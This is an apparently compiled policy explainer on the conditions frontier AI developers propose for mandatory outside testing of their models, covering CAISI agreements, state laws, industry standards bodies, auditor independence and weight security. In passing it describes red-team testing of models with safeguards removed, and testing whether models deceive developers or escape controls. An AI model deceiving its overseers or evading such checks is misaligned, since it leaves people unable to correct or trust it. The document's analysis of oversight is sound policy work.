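# The conditions frontier AI developers set for accepting outside testing of their models

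## What a testing requirement consists of and who has proposed one

In external testing of a frontier AI model, people who do not work for its developer examine the model's dangerous capabilities and the safeguards around them. Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI systems. A few companies train them, including OpenAI (the maker of ChatGPT), Anthropic (Claude) and Google DeepMind (Gemini). These companies test their own models before release, and several also let a US government office do so under voluntary agreements. No US statute requires them to. In June and July 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Demis Hassabis, who then ran Google DeepMind, each argued in writing that outside testing should be required, either immediately or eventually, and set out terms for it.

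### Tests and audits

To test whether a model would help someone make a biological weapon, an evaluator (any body that carries out external testing) gets access to it before the public does, often in a version without the safeguards that normally make it refuse. Specialists give the model the problems an attacker would have to solve, such as how to obtain a pathogen, how to grow it and what to do when a step fails. They grade the answers and compare them with what the same attacker could have found in textbooks or through a search engine. If the model adds a lot, the specialists repeat the exercise on the version that customers will get and try to persuade or trick it into answering. Together, the two rounds show what the model can do and how well its safeguards hold. The Next Web's *Five AI labs now let the US government test their models* lists routes to making biological weapons, automated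 cyberattacks and hard-to-control autonomous behaviour among the things government evaluators already look for.

A compliance audit checks whether a company followed its own safety framework, the document a frontier developer publishes on how it assesses severe risks and decides whether to release a model. Anthropic's framework for California, for instance, describes how the company assesses cyber, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, protects its models from theft and responds to incidents. An auditor would check, for example, whether Anthropic ran the biological tests it promised and switched on the safeguards that the results called for.

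A developer can pass an audit with a dangerous model if its framework is lax, or fail one with a harmless model because somebody skipped a procedure. A law that requires only audits therefore lets each company set much of its own standard. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) separates testing from auditing more clearly than the other proposals do. It proposes that the government evaluate the most capable models before public release, and that an independent third party audit the developer's compliance, internal controls and governance every year. Anthropic's Advanced AI Framework (2026) partly combines the two. Its independent evaluator would review the developer's risk report and publish that review, but the proposal still counts as external testing because the evaluator would also examine the models and assess the risk itself.

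### The parts of a testing mandate

A testing mandate is a law that requires external testing of certain models. Anyone drafting one has to settle six matters:

- Which models, and when: the threshold can rest on the computing power that went into training, on the developer's revenue or on benchmark scores. The test can come before each release, at fixed intervals, or both.
- Who tests: a government office, a private organisation, or a body that the industry pays for.
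- What the evaluator may see: at one end, only the product that customers use. At the other, the model without safeguards, the developer's internal risk assessments and even the model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Whoever copies the weights has the model, so developers treat access to them as a security problem.
- What the public may read: the full findings, a version with redactions, or nothing.
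- What follows from a bad result: advice, a fine, a delay, a ban on release, or an order to withdraw a model already in use.
- Which law governs: that of a US state, the federal government or the European Union, and whether a company that obeys one of them has thereby satisfied another.

Developers also raise the question of whether a company that submits to testing should be harder to sue afterwards. A test can work without this legal protection, so the protection is better understood as a condition for accepting testing than as part of the test itself.

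The six parts depend on one another. The power to forbid a release is worth little if the evaluator had only four days for testing and saw only the finished product. Complete access also achieves little if the findings are kept secret.

### Three questions for every condition

A mandate is toothless if a developer can lawfully release a model that failed its test, at no cost and without outsiders learning of the result. That definition gives three questions to put to any condition a developer attaches:

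1. Can a failed model still be released lawfully?
2. Does releasing it cost the developer anything?
3. Does anyone outside learn of the result?

"Outside" in the third question has to mean someone other than the developer and the evaluator, because otherwise every external test would qualify. Customers, courts, legislators, journalists and rival researchers all count, and they can act on a bad result even when the evaluator cannot.

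A mandate avoids the label if it has a good answer to just one of the questions, but some answers are worth more than others. A ban stops the release, while whether a fine does depends on its size relative to the revenue from a new model. Publication works only if customers or politicians care, and they may care too late. The questions also don't cover whether the test is any good, which depends mostly on who runs it and what they can see.

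Some conditions that look procedural change what a testing requirement does. OpenAI's proposal would give CAISI, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in the US Commerce Department, a deadline for each evaluation, and would let the developer release the model without penalty if CAISI missed it. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), a think tank, objected that the requirement would then bind developers only to the extent that CAISI had the capacity to test. The objection is sound, because a model that nobody finished testing has not failed, so there is no bad result to publish.

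### The law in December 2026

Three US states have passed frontier AI laws. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, imposes similar duties but requires incident reports within 72 hours (The Paypers, *New York RAISE Act*, November 2026). Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027 and will also require a yearly independent audit from 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster (*Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, July 2026).

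*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment, explains the reasoning behind the California law. Companies hold most of the technical expertise, so the state trusts them to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence for it, while government bodies get the means to verify their claims. The law is partly meant to gather evidence for later legislation. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, calls all three state acts transparency laws. The company's summary of its proposals, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, lists regular independent evaluation among the things that California and New York do not yet require.

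The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate those models and reduce the systemic risks they find. OpenAI points out in its blueprint that US companies have also signed the code of practice that goes with the Act.

There is a federal executive order on testing but no statute. President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, on 2 June 2026. It gave several agencies 60 days to build a classified benchmark of AI models' cyber capabilities and design a voluntary framework for government access to models before release. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) uses the benchmark to decide whether a model is a "covered frontier model". Under the framework, developers can give the government access to such models for up to 30 days before release.

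The order's wording is narrower than news reports usually convey. The 30 days run up to the model's release to "other trusted partners", a group that gets the model early, not to its public release. The benchmark covers only cyber capabilities, so it excludes the biological test described above. The order also expressly says its provisions may not be read as authorizing mandatory licensing or preclearance. Gizmodo reported that an earlier draft had a 90-day window.

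The framework is secret. In early August, officials went through the finished text with companies in private meetings, and Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that only participating companies would get the details. It was still unpublished on 10 September, when CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) appeared. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the administration has since declined to give key documents to a nonprofit that sued for them, despite an agreement the two sides reached in September. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) also criticizes the framework's design because the NSA's director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, and nobody outside can catch a mistake.

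### The voluntary agreements with CAISI

Most public information about US government testing concerns CAISI, which began under President Biden as the AI Safety Institute. It announced agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024, as MeriTalk recounts, and later renegotiated both to fit the Trump administration's priorities. On 5 May 2026 it added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Elon Musk's xAI.

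The agreements cover evaluation before release, further assessment after release, and joint research. NIST, CAISI's parent agency, reported in *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* that CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on advanced models that were still unreleased. Developers frequently provide versions with safeguards reduced or removed. Staff from other agencies may take part, and testing can take place in classified facilities. The voluntary system therefore already gives evaluators fairly extensive access.

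The agreements are weak on what happens after a test. The Next Web explains that they have no basis in statute, that a company can withdraw at any time, and that CAISI can neither compel disclosure nor delay a release. A developer that found something alarming in its own model could lawfully keep the model from CAISI and release it anyway.

This arrangement does poorly on the three questions. A model that did badly could go on sale the next day without penalty under the agreement. Outsiders might not learn the result, because officials reportedly directed CAISI to stop publishing its reports. Gizmodo, drawing on reporting by The Wall Street Journal, names the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, as one of those officials. Budd (2026), a US senator, raised the matter with Cairncross in *CAISI Letter*, dated 26 June. If CAISI's findings stay inside government, a mandate with the same terms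 as these agreements would count as toothless. The order's voluntary review does no better, since the benchmark is classified and the access comes with nondisclosure terms.

However, the federal government has other powers, and in the summer of 2026 it used or threatened to use them to restrict models from Anthropic and OpenAI. A developer that releases a worrying model may therefore face consequences in practice, but no published rule specifies what they would be or when they would apply.

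### The developers' proposals

OpenAI's blueprint came first. It is dated 2 June 2026, the same day as the executive order, and the company announced it a day later in *A blueprint for democratic governance of frontier AI* (2026). OpenAI wants Congress to require a CAISI evaluation of the most capable models before public release, once CAISI has the staff and expertise. CAISI would recommend changes but could not block a release.

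Anthropic published its Advanced AI Framework on 10 June, together with a personal essay by its chief executive, Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential* (Quartz, 2026). Under the framework, developers would have to engage an independent evaluator regularly, and legislators would choose from a list of options for blocking or deterring dangerous releases. Amodei, who uses the Federal Aviation Administration's certification of aircraft as his template, writes more bluntly that the release of an unsafe AI model should be "blocked or reversed".

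Hassabis followed on 14 July with *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*. It proposes a standards body that industry would mostly fund and the federal government would oversee, similar to FINRA, through which US brokerage firms regulate themselves. Review would at first be voluntary and take place up to 30 days before release. Passing it could later become a condition of entering the US market.

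OpenAI's blueprint and Anthropic's framework are company positions, so they carry more weight as commitments than Hassabis's essay, which he published on his own Substack page. He signed it as chief executive but gave up that post within weeks to become Google DeepMind's chairman, as Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* (2026) reported. Both facts make the essay weaker evidence of what Google would accept.

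Axios' *Behind the Curtain* found "remarkably similar prescriptions" among the three leaders and cited Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, as saying that everyone at the frontier now accepts third-party testing. They do agree on the principle, but Axios overstates their agreement on consequences. It says all three want a body that can limit access to dangerous systems, whereas OpenAI's blueprint denies CAISI that power. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, separately proposed in the Financial Times a US-led international forum that would use access to frontier models as leverage. Axios also notes that startups and open-source developers would find a complex certification process much harder than the three companies would, and reports critics' fear that such rules may entrench the biggest AI companies. That concern is a reason to read the conditions closely, though it does not show that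 any of them is wrong.

### Microsoft, xAI, Meta and Amazon

Microsoft's proposals have become less specific. In 2023 it wanted the US government to license highly capable models and the data centres that run them (Fortune, 2023). In July 2026 its president, Brad Smith, told Fortune (2026) that the government lacks the tools it needs and should have "enough of a touch" without being heavy-handed. That month he also defended the government's decision to act on a security warning about an Anthropic model, but criticised how it acted. He told The Next Web (2026) that officials had found only one regulatory tool, an export control. Microsoft accepts testing by both CAISI and the UK's AI Security Institute, according to ITPro's *Microsoft joins competitors in handing over AI models for advanced testing*.

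xAI has its agreement with CAISI, and Musk publicly praised Hassabis's proposal, as did Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella. Praise on social media commits neither company to any particular term.

Meta and Amazon are not among the five companies with CAISI agreements. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, set out a different arrangement in August 2026. According to Axios' *Zuckerberg* (2026), Meta's independent board will have the power to approve the safety criteria for model releases and to review whether releases meet them. This is closer to a compliance audit against Meta's own criteria than to an external test. Meta is also making the weights of some new models public. It cannot recall weights once other people have downloaded them, so testing those models after release would come too late to prevent much harm.

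## Who may do the testing: government, private evaluators or an industry body

OpenAI names a government office as the main tester, Anthropic names private evaluators, and Hassabis names a new standards body. Since Hassabis published his essay, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have moved towards an industry body without federal oversight, an arrangement that none of these documents describes.

### What each proposal says

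OpenAI divides outside scrutiny into three jobs. Before release, CAISI would test what a model can do, how well its safeguards work and how much risk remains in the product that customers get. Large developers would "annually retain an independent third party" to audit their compliance. Developers above certain capability thresholds would also undergo periodic technical assessments by CAISI-certified organisations.

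The periodic assessments are meant to catch what a test before release would miss. OpenAI's priorities for them include powerful models that a company uses only internally, the security of its models, and its progress towards recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up the development of further AI. The assessors would use CAISI's methods and report to CAISI. The blueprint does not specify who would choose and pay them. For the yearly compliance audit, it says the developer would "retain" an auditor, which means the developer hires its own.

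Anthropic's proposal would rely on private evaluators from the start. Within six months of a law's enactment, each covered developer would have to "regularly engage at least one qualified independent evaluator". The evaluator would examine the models, gather information about safeguards and give its own view of four risks: biological weapons, offensive cyber operations, loss of control, and automated research that could make any of the other three worse. Anthropic defines independence as having no financial interest in the developer and no major conflicts of interest among the reviewers. It presumably doesn't count the evaluator's fee as a financial interest, since it lists pooled funding only as a possible addition.

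No developer's proposal asks for testing by government alone. Anthropic comes closest, writing in its framework that a government agency would "ideally" be able to do the evaluator's whole job, and that such a function "could eventually supplement or even substitute for an independent evaluator ecosystem". OpenAI rejects the idea. It wants companies to stay free to share models with outside researchers and testers before or during CAISI's review, arguing that good evaluation needs "multiple sources of expertise rather than a single institutional gatekeeper". Microsoft accepts testing by the American and British government institutes but does not ask that they be the only testers.

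Hassabis's proposed standards body would have a board that includes independent technical experts and open-source representatives. Its funding would "likely mostly come from industry", because it would need to hire the best people and pay for the computing power for large-scale tests. The body would write the test protocols and work with federal agencies and the US National Labs on national security tests. Third-party auditors could help with the other tests.

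The body would at first develop its evaluations in consultation with the companies it tests. Later it would write "held-out tests", which developers never see in advance and so cannot train their models to pass. Until then, a good score would be fairly weak evidence, because the developers would know roughly what the tests contained.

### How far the FINRA comparison holds

FINRA, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, is a private organisation that supervises US brokerage firms and is funded by them. Its authority comes from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal securities regulator. The SEC "essentially farms out oversight" to FINRA, according to *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026), a Bloomberg report in Claims Journal. Federal law requires nearly every brokerage that deals with the public to join. FINRA can fine or expel its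 members, and the SEC must approve most of its rules. An AI body would have none of these powers unless Congress granted them.

A frontier AI body would also have far fewer members than FINRA, which supervises roughly 3,000 firms and so can't be damaged much by any one of them withholding its goodwill. The AI body would have perhaps half a dozen members, which together would supply nearly all of the models it tests. Each would also provide a large part of its budget, so if one left, the body would lose that funding as well as the member's models.

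In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, Vinh Nguyen, Elham Tabassi and Kat Duffy say they think an industry body like FINRA could work, but that most of its design is unsettled. Nguyen was the NSA's chief AI officer and Tabassi was NIST's chief AI adviser. They compare industry funding of such a body to credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when the companies that issued securities paid the agencies that rated them. FINRA addresses this problem with a board on which public governors outnumber industry representatives. Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy warn of "composition drift", in which the public members acquire conflicts of interest of their own and the board's attention moves away from public priorities.

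Two of their other objections have no counterpart in finance. The first is that a frontier AI tester would routinely produce findings that are national security assets, which FINRA's examinations have never done, and that its early access to every company's models would make it one of the world's best targets for spies. The second is that governments in Brussels, London, Seoul and Tokyo would hesitate to let an American industry-funded body set international standards.

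Their remedy is to separate funding by function. Only neutral, non-industry funds would pay for defining what "safe" and "tested" mean, while companies could pay for the testing tools that all evaluators share. This usefully corrects Hassabis, who argues from the cost of talent and computing power. Those costs are real, but deciding what counts as a pass costs little by comparison, so the expense of testing is no reason for industry to fund that decision.

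### The White House proposal and the stalled order

Bloomberg reported on 17 July, three days after Hassabis published, that the White House was reviewing a similar plan of its own, which Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop. An independent regulator would vet models and report to the SEC, and Wall Street and the AI companies would have a larger role in setting safety standards. The plan was partly a response to complaints from developers. In June, export controls had led Anthropic to disable two models temporarily, and OpenAI had significantly changed one of its own at the government's request before releasing it. Both companies called the government's moves excessive.

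Nobody had settled how the plan's regulator would be funded, which tests it would run or what exactly the SEC would do, and President Trump had not yet reviewed the plan. Claims Journal also quotes David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advises Trump on technology, as complaining that America was "tying itself in knots", partly by pushing for government approval of models.

The administration drafted an executive order, which then stalled. Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, writes that the draft failed to win enough support inside the administration. 李, in *谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织*, a Chinese summary of reporting by The Information, attributes the stall to public opposition from Meta's Mark Zuckerberg and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang. The two accounts are compatible, since opposition from two such prominent executives may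 well be why the draft lacked support. According to 李, the White House then told Google, Anthropic and OpenAI to agree on standards among themselves before the government got further involved.

### The Standards Authority for Frontier AI

The Information's *Inside the AI Industry's Behind-the-Scenes Push to Police Itself* dates the discussions between OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to before 12 September, when Amodei called on AI companies to coordinate on testing and auditing. OpenAI confirmed the joint work on 15 September and said the idea came from Hassabis's proposal, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026).

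By then the plan no longer included the federal oversight that Hassabis had proposed. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* describes a body that the companies would set up "on their own, without government oversight", by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. Its tentative name is the Standards Authority for Frontier AI.

The Authority would accredit auditors, support third-party testing before release, write rules for reporting safety incidents and spell out how companies should carry out their existing voluntary promises. The working group has not decided whether the Authority should test models itself. Some members want it to supplement the testing done by CAISI, whose resources they consider too small, but nobody has worked out how the two would divide the work.

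The Authority's reach is also uncertain. It would set the benchmarks used to determine which models need evaluation. Meta and many open-source developers would probably not be included in the first round, though they could come under the Authority's standards once their models were capable enough. Stan notes that the companies have not set out any enforcement powers.

People under discussion to lead the Authority include Condoleezza Rice, the former secretary of state, and Arati Prabhakar, who directed the White House science office under President Biden. The working group had not yet approached some of the people on its list. Beth Barnes, who founded the nonprofit METR, is a candidate for scientific adviser. METR tests frontier models, so the Authority could end up accrediting an organisation whose head advises it. The field has so few experts that such overlaps are hard to avoid, which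 is a reason for strict rules on who takes part in which decision.

Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, accused the big American developers of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. He accepts that AI needs guardrails but disputes who should write them. Gomez has a commercial interest, but so do the three companies, since the benchmark used to decide who needs testing can also determine who bears the cost. Cooperation between competitors also carries a legal risk, and the developers already face an antitrust suit.

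A different doubt comes from someone who worked with the Frontier Model Forum, a safety group that Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft founded in 2023. In 李's summary, this person says that companies and policymakers sometimes respond to worries about risk by setting up a new organisation, without solving much.

Under the reported plan, the Authority would not amount to a testing mandate. A private body cannot make it unlawful to release a model that failed, and the companies have announced no penalty for doing so and no duty to publish the failure. The developers would also pay for and oversee the definitions, which Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy advise keeping away from industry money. Common test methods and a common form for incident reports would still help any later regulator, and three rival companies can agree on them faster than Congress can.

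### The accord and the Super Intelligence Force

On 29 September Trump and six companies (Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia) signed the two-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is the administration's new term for AI. The companies agreed to four layers of control: internal controls on models, an internal team that checks those controls, an independent external auditor or evaluator, and a board committee that oversees the rest (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*).

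The external audit is a limited check. The auditor assesses whether the company's controls are working, which is close to a compliance audit and need not involve testing what the model can do. The accord creates no regulatory requirement. Trump called it "morally binding" and told reporters that AI firms should police themselves. Even so, Meta and Nvidia have publicly accepted outside auditors, only months after their chief executives reportedly helped block an order that would have gone further.

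Trump then set up a task force, the Super Intelligence Force, and put Jay Clayton in charge (Fortune, *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton*, 2026). Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chaired the SEC from 2017 to 2020, so he has experience of supervising FINRA. The task force adopted its charter on 15 October, which started a 120-day window to work out how the government should handle AI (Gold, *White House's AI task force gets to work*, 2026). The window closes on 12 February 2027, around when the three companies hope to launch their Authority.

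The first meeting commissioned a report from the President's science advisers on three areas of risk: cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity, and "model control and accountability". It did not discuss any new laws or rules. Clayton and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, will run a working group on the accord. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) adds that a defence official will build a system for developers to warn the government of breaches and jailbreaks. This system would give officials more information but would not change who tests the models.

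According to *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (Daws, 2026), Clayton may also let industry leaders set up a self-regulatory organisation for safety and security standards. That would bring the Authority, or something like it, back under some federal supervision. This is the only report of the move so far, and it describes only a possibility.

Others are pressing for a larger federal role. In October Senator Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the committee that oversees the Commerce Department, put forward a plan for federal testing. *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, proposed that developers disclose how they use AI to build new models. OpenAI wants certified assessors to collect much the same information for CAISI.

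### Secrets and staff

Government testers have resources that private ones lack, which OpenAI lists as classified intelligence, expertise in defence against cyber, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, and secure computing environments. The advantage is clearest for nuclear weapons, because grading a model's answers about weapon design requires knowing which answers are right, and US law keeps most of that knowledge secret. An evaluator without a security clearance could record that an answer was long and confident, but not whether the design would work.

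The secrecy argument for government testing is good for weapons risks but weaker for other risks. Classified files are little help in finding out whether a model deceives its developer or tries to escape its controls. The people who know how to test for that mostly work at AI companies and a few nonprofits, and the Council on Foreign Relations article warns that such expertise has increasingly moved into the private sector. Secrecy is therefore a reason to reserve certain tests for government, and Hassabis's proposal partly does this by involving federal agencies and the National Labs.

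Opponents of a government tester reply that it cannot hire enough people. OpenAI partly concedes this. The mandatory test it proposes would begin only when CAISI was ready, and it asks Congress to let CAISI recruit quickly and pay competitively. But the private sector has a shortage too. Anthropic admits that "a mature independent evaluation ecosystem does not yet exist". If only a few dozen people can properly test a frontier model for dangerous biology, splitting them among four evaluators and a government office would not ease the shortage.

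Industry can pay for testing without employing the testers. The Food and Drug Administration has charged drug makers fees for reviewing new medicines since 1992, and its own staff still make the decisions. Critics complain that the fees bring the agency too close to the industry, but a drug maker at least cannot take its application to a friendlier agency. A levy on frontier developers could pay for government testers in the same way. This weakens Hassabis's case for an industry body, because the levy could also buy the talent and computing power that he presents as the main advantage of industry funding.

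The Institute for Security and Technology argues that, with only about five frontier developers, there is no need for a private market in testing. Markets are useful when many buyers need a service and sellers can compete on quality and price. Here a single office could in principle serve every buyer. A small market also makes evaluators more dependent on the developers they test, since an evaluator that annoys one of five possible clients risks losing a fifth of its market.

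But a single tester's mistakes can go unnoticed, and a government tester answers to politicians. Officials reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing its reports in 2026, and no other body had the same access and could publish in its place. This is the best argument for OpenAI's refusal to accept a single gatekeeper. It supports having private evaluators alongside the government, but not letting a developer choose its tester.

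### The Gujarat trial

Most of the debate about paid auditors relies on analogy, but there is also a good experiment from the Indian state of Gujarat. Certain industrial plants there had to submit yearly environmental audits, and each plant chose and paid its own auditor. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the state's pollution regulator to change that arrangement for some plants and compare them with the rest.

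The two-year trial covered 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. A lottery put 233 of them in the treatment group and left the others under the old rules. For the treated plants the researchers changed several things at once:

- They assigned auditors to plants at random.
- They paid the auditors a flat fee from a central pool.
- They had independent engineers go back to some of the plants and repeat the readings.
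- In the second year, they tied the auditors' pay to how accurate their readings had been.

Under the old rules, auditors reported that 7% of plants broke the limit for particulates (soot and dust), when 59% did. Their readings clustered just below the limit, where an auditor would put an invented number to make it look plausible. In the treatment group, which used the new rules, auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met the limit. Some auditors worked under both sets of rules at the same time and reported more truthfully under the new ones, so the improvement didn't come simply from hiring more honest auditors.

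Treated plants also cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average, a moderate fall. This matters for AI because accurate test reports are only a means to safer models. The Gujarat regulator could punish plants that broke the limits, and without that power truthful audits might have had much less effect.

AI evaluators have the same incentive, because one that wants to be hired again has a reason to please whoever does the hiring. But the Gujarat trial changed four things together, so it doesn't show whether random assignment would have been enough without the central pool or the repeat readings. Smoke from a chimney is also much easier to measure than the danger of a model. An engineer can return with the same instrument and get a comparable number, whereas two competent teams can honestly disagree about how much a model would help someone make a pathogen. This gives an AI evaluator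 more room to be lenient without reporting a false figure, so the problem is likely to be worse in AI than in Gujarat.

### Boeing and the FAA

US law lets the Federal Aviation Administration, Amodei's template for AI regulation, delegate parts of its certification work to employees of the aircraft manufacturer, who then act on the FAA's behalf. The agency has relied on them for decades because the manufacturer has more engineers and knows its product better. AI developers now give the same reasons.

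Boeing's 737 MAX went through this system. Its new software, MCAS, could push the nose down based on data from a single sensor. Two crashes, in October 2018 and March 2019, killed 346 people. Boeing had made MCAS more powerful during development, and the FAA's engineers did not fully understand what it could do when they certified the aircraft.

*The Design, Development and Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, 2020) found that Boeing had withheld important information from the FAA and that the Boeing employees who acted as examiners on the FAA's behalf had conflicts of interest. In a 2016 internal survey, 39% of the examiners who responded said they had felt undue pressure, and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. Congress kept delegation afterwards but tightened the rules. The FAA now approves the individual examiners,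 companies face penalties for interfering with them, and the agency must review the assumptions behind a critical new system before delegating work on it.

One disaster cannot show how often delegation fails, and aircraft that went through the same system have flown safely for decades. The examiners were also Boeing's own staff, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic propose outside firms. The case is more relevant to the accord, under which companies mostly police themselves, and to the early phase of Hassabis's plan, in which developers help write the tests. It also matters for any government that delegates testing, because the FAA was formally in charge throughout but lacked the information to notice what it was missing. If CAISI certified private assessors but never tested models itself, it could end up in the same position.

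### Remedies for evaluator shopping

Of the three, only Anthropic names the problem that the Gujarat trial measured. It uses the term "evaluator shopping" for the risk that companies may look for the evaluator that asks the least of them and judges them most generously. Its remedies resemble the changes made in Gujarat but have some important gaps.

| | Gujarat trial | Anthropic's framework |
|---|---|---|
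| Who picks the examiner | A lottery | The developer. Agencies could randomly assign highly rated evaluators, "particularly in high-stakes cases" |
| Who pays | A central pool, at a flat fee | Not fixed. Government money or a common industry fund are options |
| Who checks the examiner | Independent engineers, who repeat some of the readings | Agencies, which could rate evaluators on criteria such as the rigour of their public reasoning |
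| Reward for accuracy | Higher pay in the second year | None, beyond the rating |

Anthropic also wants evaluators to certify that they are independent before they can qualify. They might have to disclose their funding, shareholdings, board seats and past employment, and wait for a time before taking a job with a developer. These rules are sensible, but they wouldn't have caught much in Gujarat, where the hope of a contract the next year was enough to make auditors misreport a factory's emissions, even if they owned no shares in it.

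Random assignment and pooled funding would deal with that hope, but Anthropic leaves both optional. It does firmly require the developer to engage somebody qualified. A legislator who copied only the mandatory parts would create a system quite close to the one that failed in Gujarat, with the one real improvement that evaluators would have to publish their reviews. Under one of Anthropic's enforcement options, an agency could also act when an evaluator was not sufficiently disinterested or qualified.

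Rating evaluators on their published reasoning is the weakest of the remedies, because a false audit can be very well argued. The Gujarat researchers caught the misreporting through repeat measurements. The closest equivalent for AI would be for CAISI to retest a random sample of the models that private evaluators had passed, which none of the three proposals includes. Retesting a sample would take far fewer staff than testing every model, and it would give the government a reason to maintain its own expertise, which the FAA had partly failed to do.

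Random assignment would require a developer to open its most sensitive systems to an evaluator it had not chosen and might not trust. With five developers and three or four qualified evaluators, the same developer and evaluator would also be paired again within a year or two. But an evaluator could no longer get work by being lenient, which was the incentive that distorted pollution audits in Gujarat.

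OpenAI's safeguard is certification of evaluators by CAISI, together with common standards and methods. This keeps out incompetent evaluators but does little to stop a developer from choosing the most lenient certified firm. Hassabis largely avoids this problem by having one body test every developer's models, although the body's members could together press it to be lenient with all of them.

### The audits that Illinois kept

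State legislatures have already debated this question for compliance audits. California's first attempt at a frontier AI law, SB 1047, would have required yearly third-party audits, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. A 2025 draft of its successor, SB 53, would have required similar audits starting in 2030. The delay suggests that the drafters expected it to take years for auditors to become available. The version that passed in September 2025 does not require audits.

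New York also dropped a requirement for outside audits. The RAISE Act, as Assemblymember Alex Bores introduced it in March 2025, would have required large developers to hire a third party each year to audit their compliance, but the law that Governor Kathy Hochul signed that December does not. Both states' evidence that developers follow their published safety frameworks comes mainly from the developers' own reports, whistleblowers and whatever state lawyers can find out after something has gone wrong.

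Illinois restored the audit in SB 315, effective from 2028. OpenAI treats the three state laws as the foundation for federal legislation, and only the Illinois law includes an audit. OpenAI's description of a federal audit is therefore probably a fair guide to what the Illinois auditors will check. They would assess whether the developer met its safety obligations, and in particular whether it followed its own framework and had the internal controls and governance to do so. The description does not require them to test a model.

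The yearly audit in Illinois also makes it more urgent to settle who accredits auditors. The Standards Authority for Frontier AI plans to accredit them and could be operating a year before the first Illinois audits begin. Unless the state sets its own qualifications, a developer could meet its legal duty by hiring an auditor accredited by a body that the developer helped set up.

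## What testers may see: protecting model weights while giving access

Developers want assurance that testing won't let anyone steal their models, whoever the tester is. Anthropic wants security to be a legal duty for evaluators, and OpenAI wants government testers to have classified computers. Both requests are reasonable, but a developer can also cite security as a reason to show evaluators so little that they will rarely find anything wrong.

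### What a thief would get

A developer normally keeps a model's weights on its own servers. Customers send text and get text back, so the developer can refuse a request, watch for misuse, close an account or withdraw the model. None of these controls works against somebody who has copied the weights. With enough hardware, a thief can run the model and train it a little further so that it stops refusing dangerous requests.

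The harm from stolen weights depends on what the model can do. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) reports that Anthropic's Mythos found thousands of previously unknown vulnerabilities across virtually every major operating system and browser, and wrote working exploits for them without human guidance, sometimes for less than $50 a run. A criminal group that stole the model would have the same ability without any safeguards. Anthropic argues that a model isn't safe if somebody can steal it, however safe it is to release, and lists sophisticated state actors among the likely thieves.

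METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template based mainly on the EU's code of practice, bases its security requirements on a model's capabilities. One threshold is the ability to solve, half the time, hacking challenges that would take a typical human expert eight hours. Before developing a model with this ability, a company would have to meet "SL3", a security level defined by the research organisation RAND and meant to stop most attackers from stealing the weights.

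The evaluator METR (2026) disclosed in August that outsiders had targeted its systems in two incidents that year. It believes they reached nothing sensitive, but one group seemed to be after money and may have been looking for access to frontier models. The Next Web's *OpenAI says it has overtaken Anthropic* recounts security failures in test environments in July 2026, which also gave developers reason to protect their weights when giving testers access. Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that OpenAI has since imposed stricter rules on work with its strongest cyber models, including isolated test environments, restricted network access and stronger protection of weights.

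### Testing without handing over the weights

An evaluator almost never needs its own copy of a model. It can connect through an API, the kind of interface software companies use to build products on ChatGPT, while the weights stay on the developer's servers. METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol this way in June, with access to the final model, a "railfree" version and the model's raw reasoning. Someone who stole an evaluator's login could misuse the model until the developer cancelled the login. That would be serious, but the developer would have no way to cut off someone who had stolen the weights.

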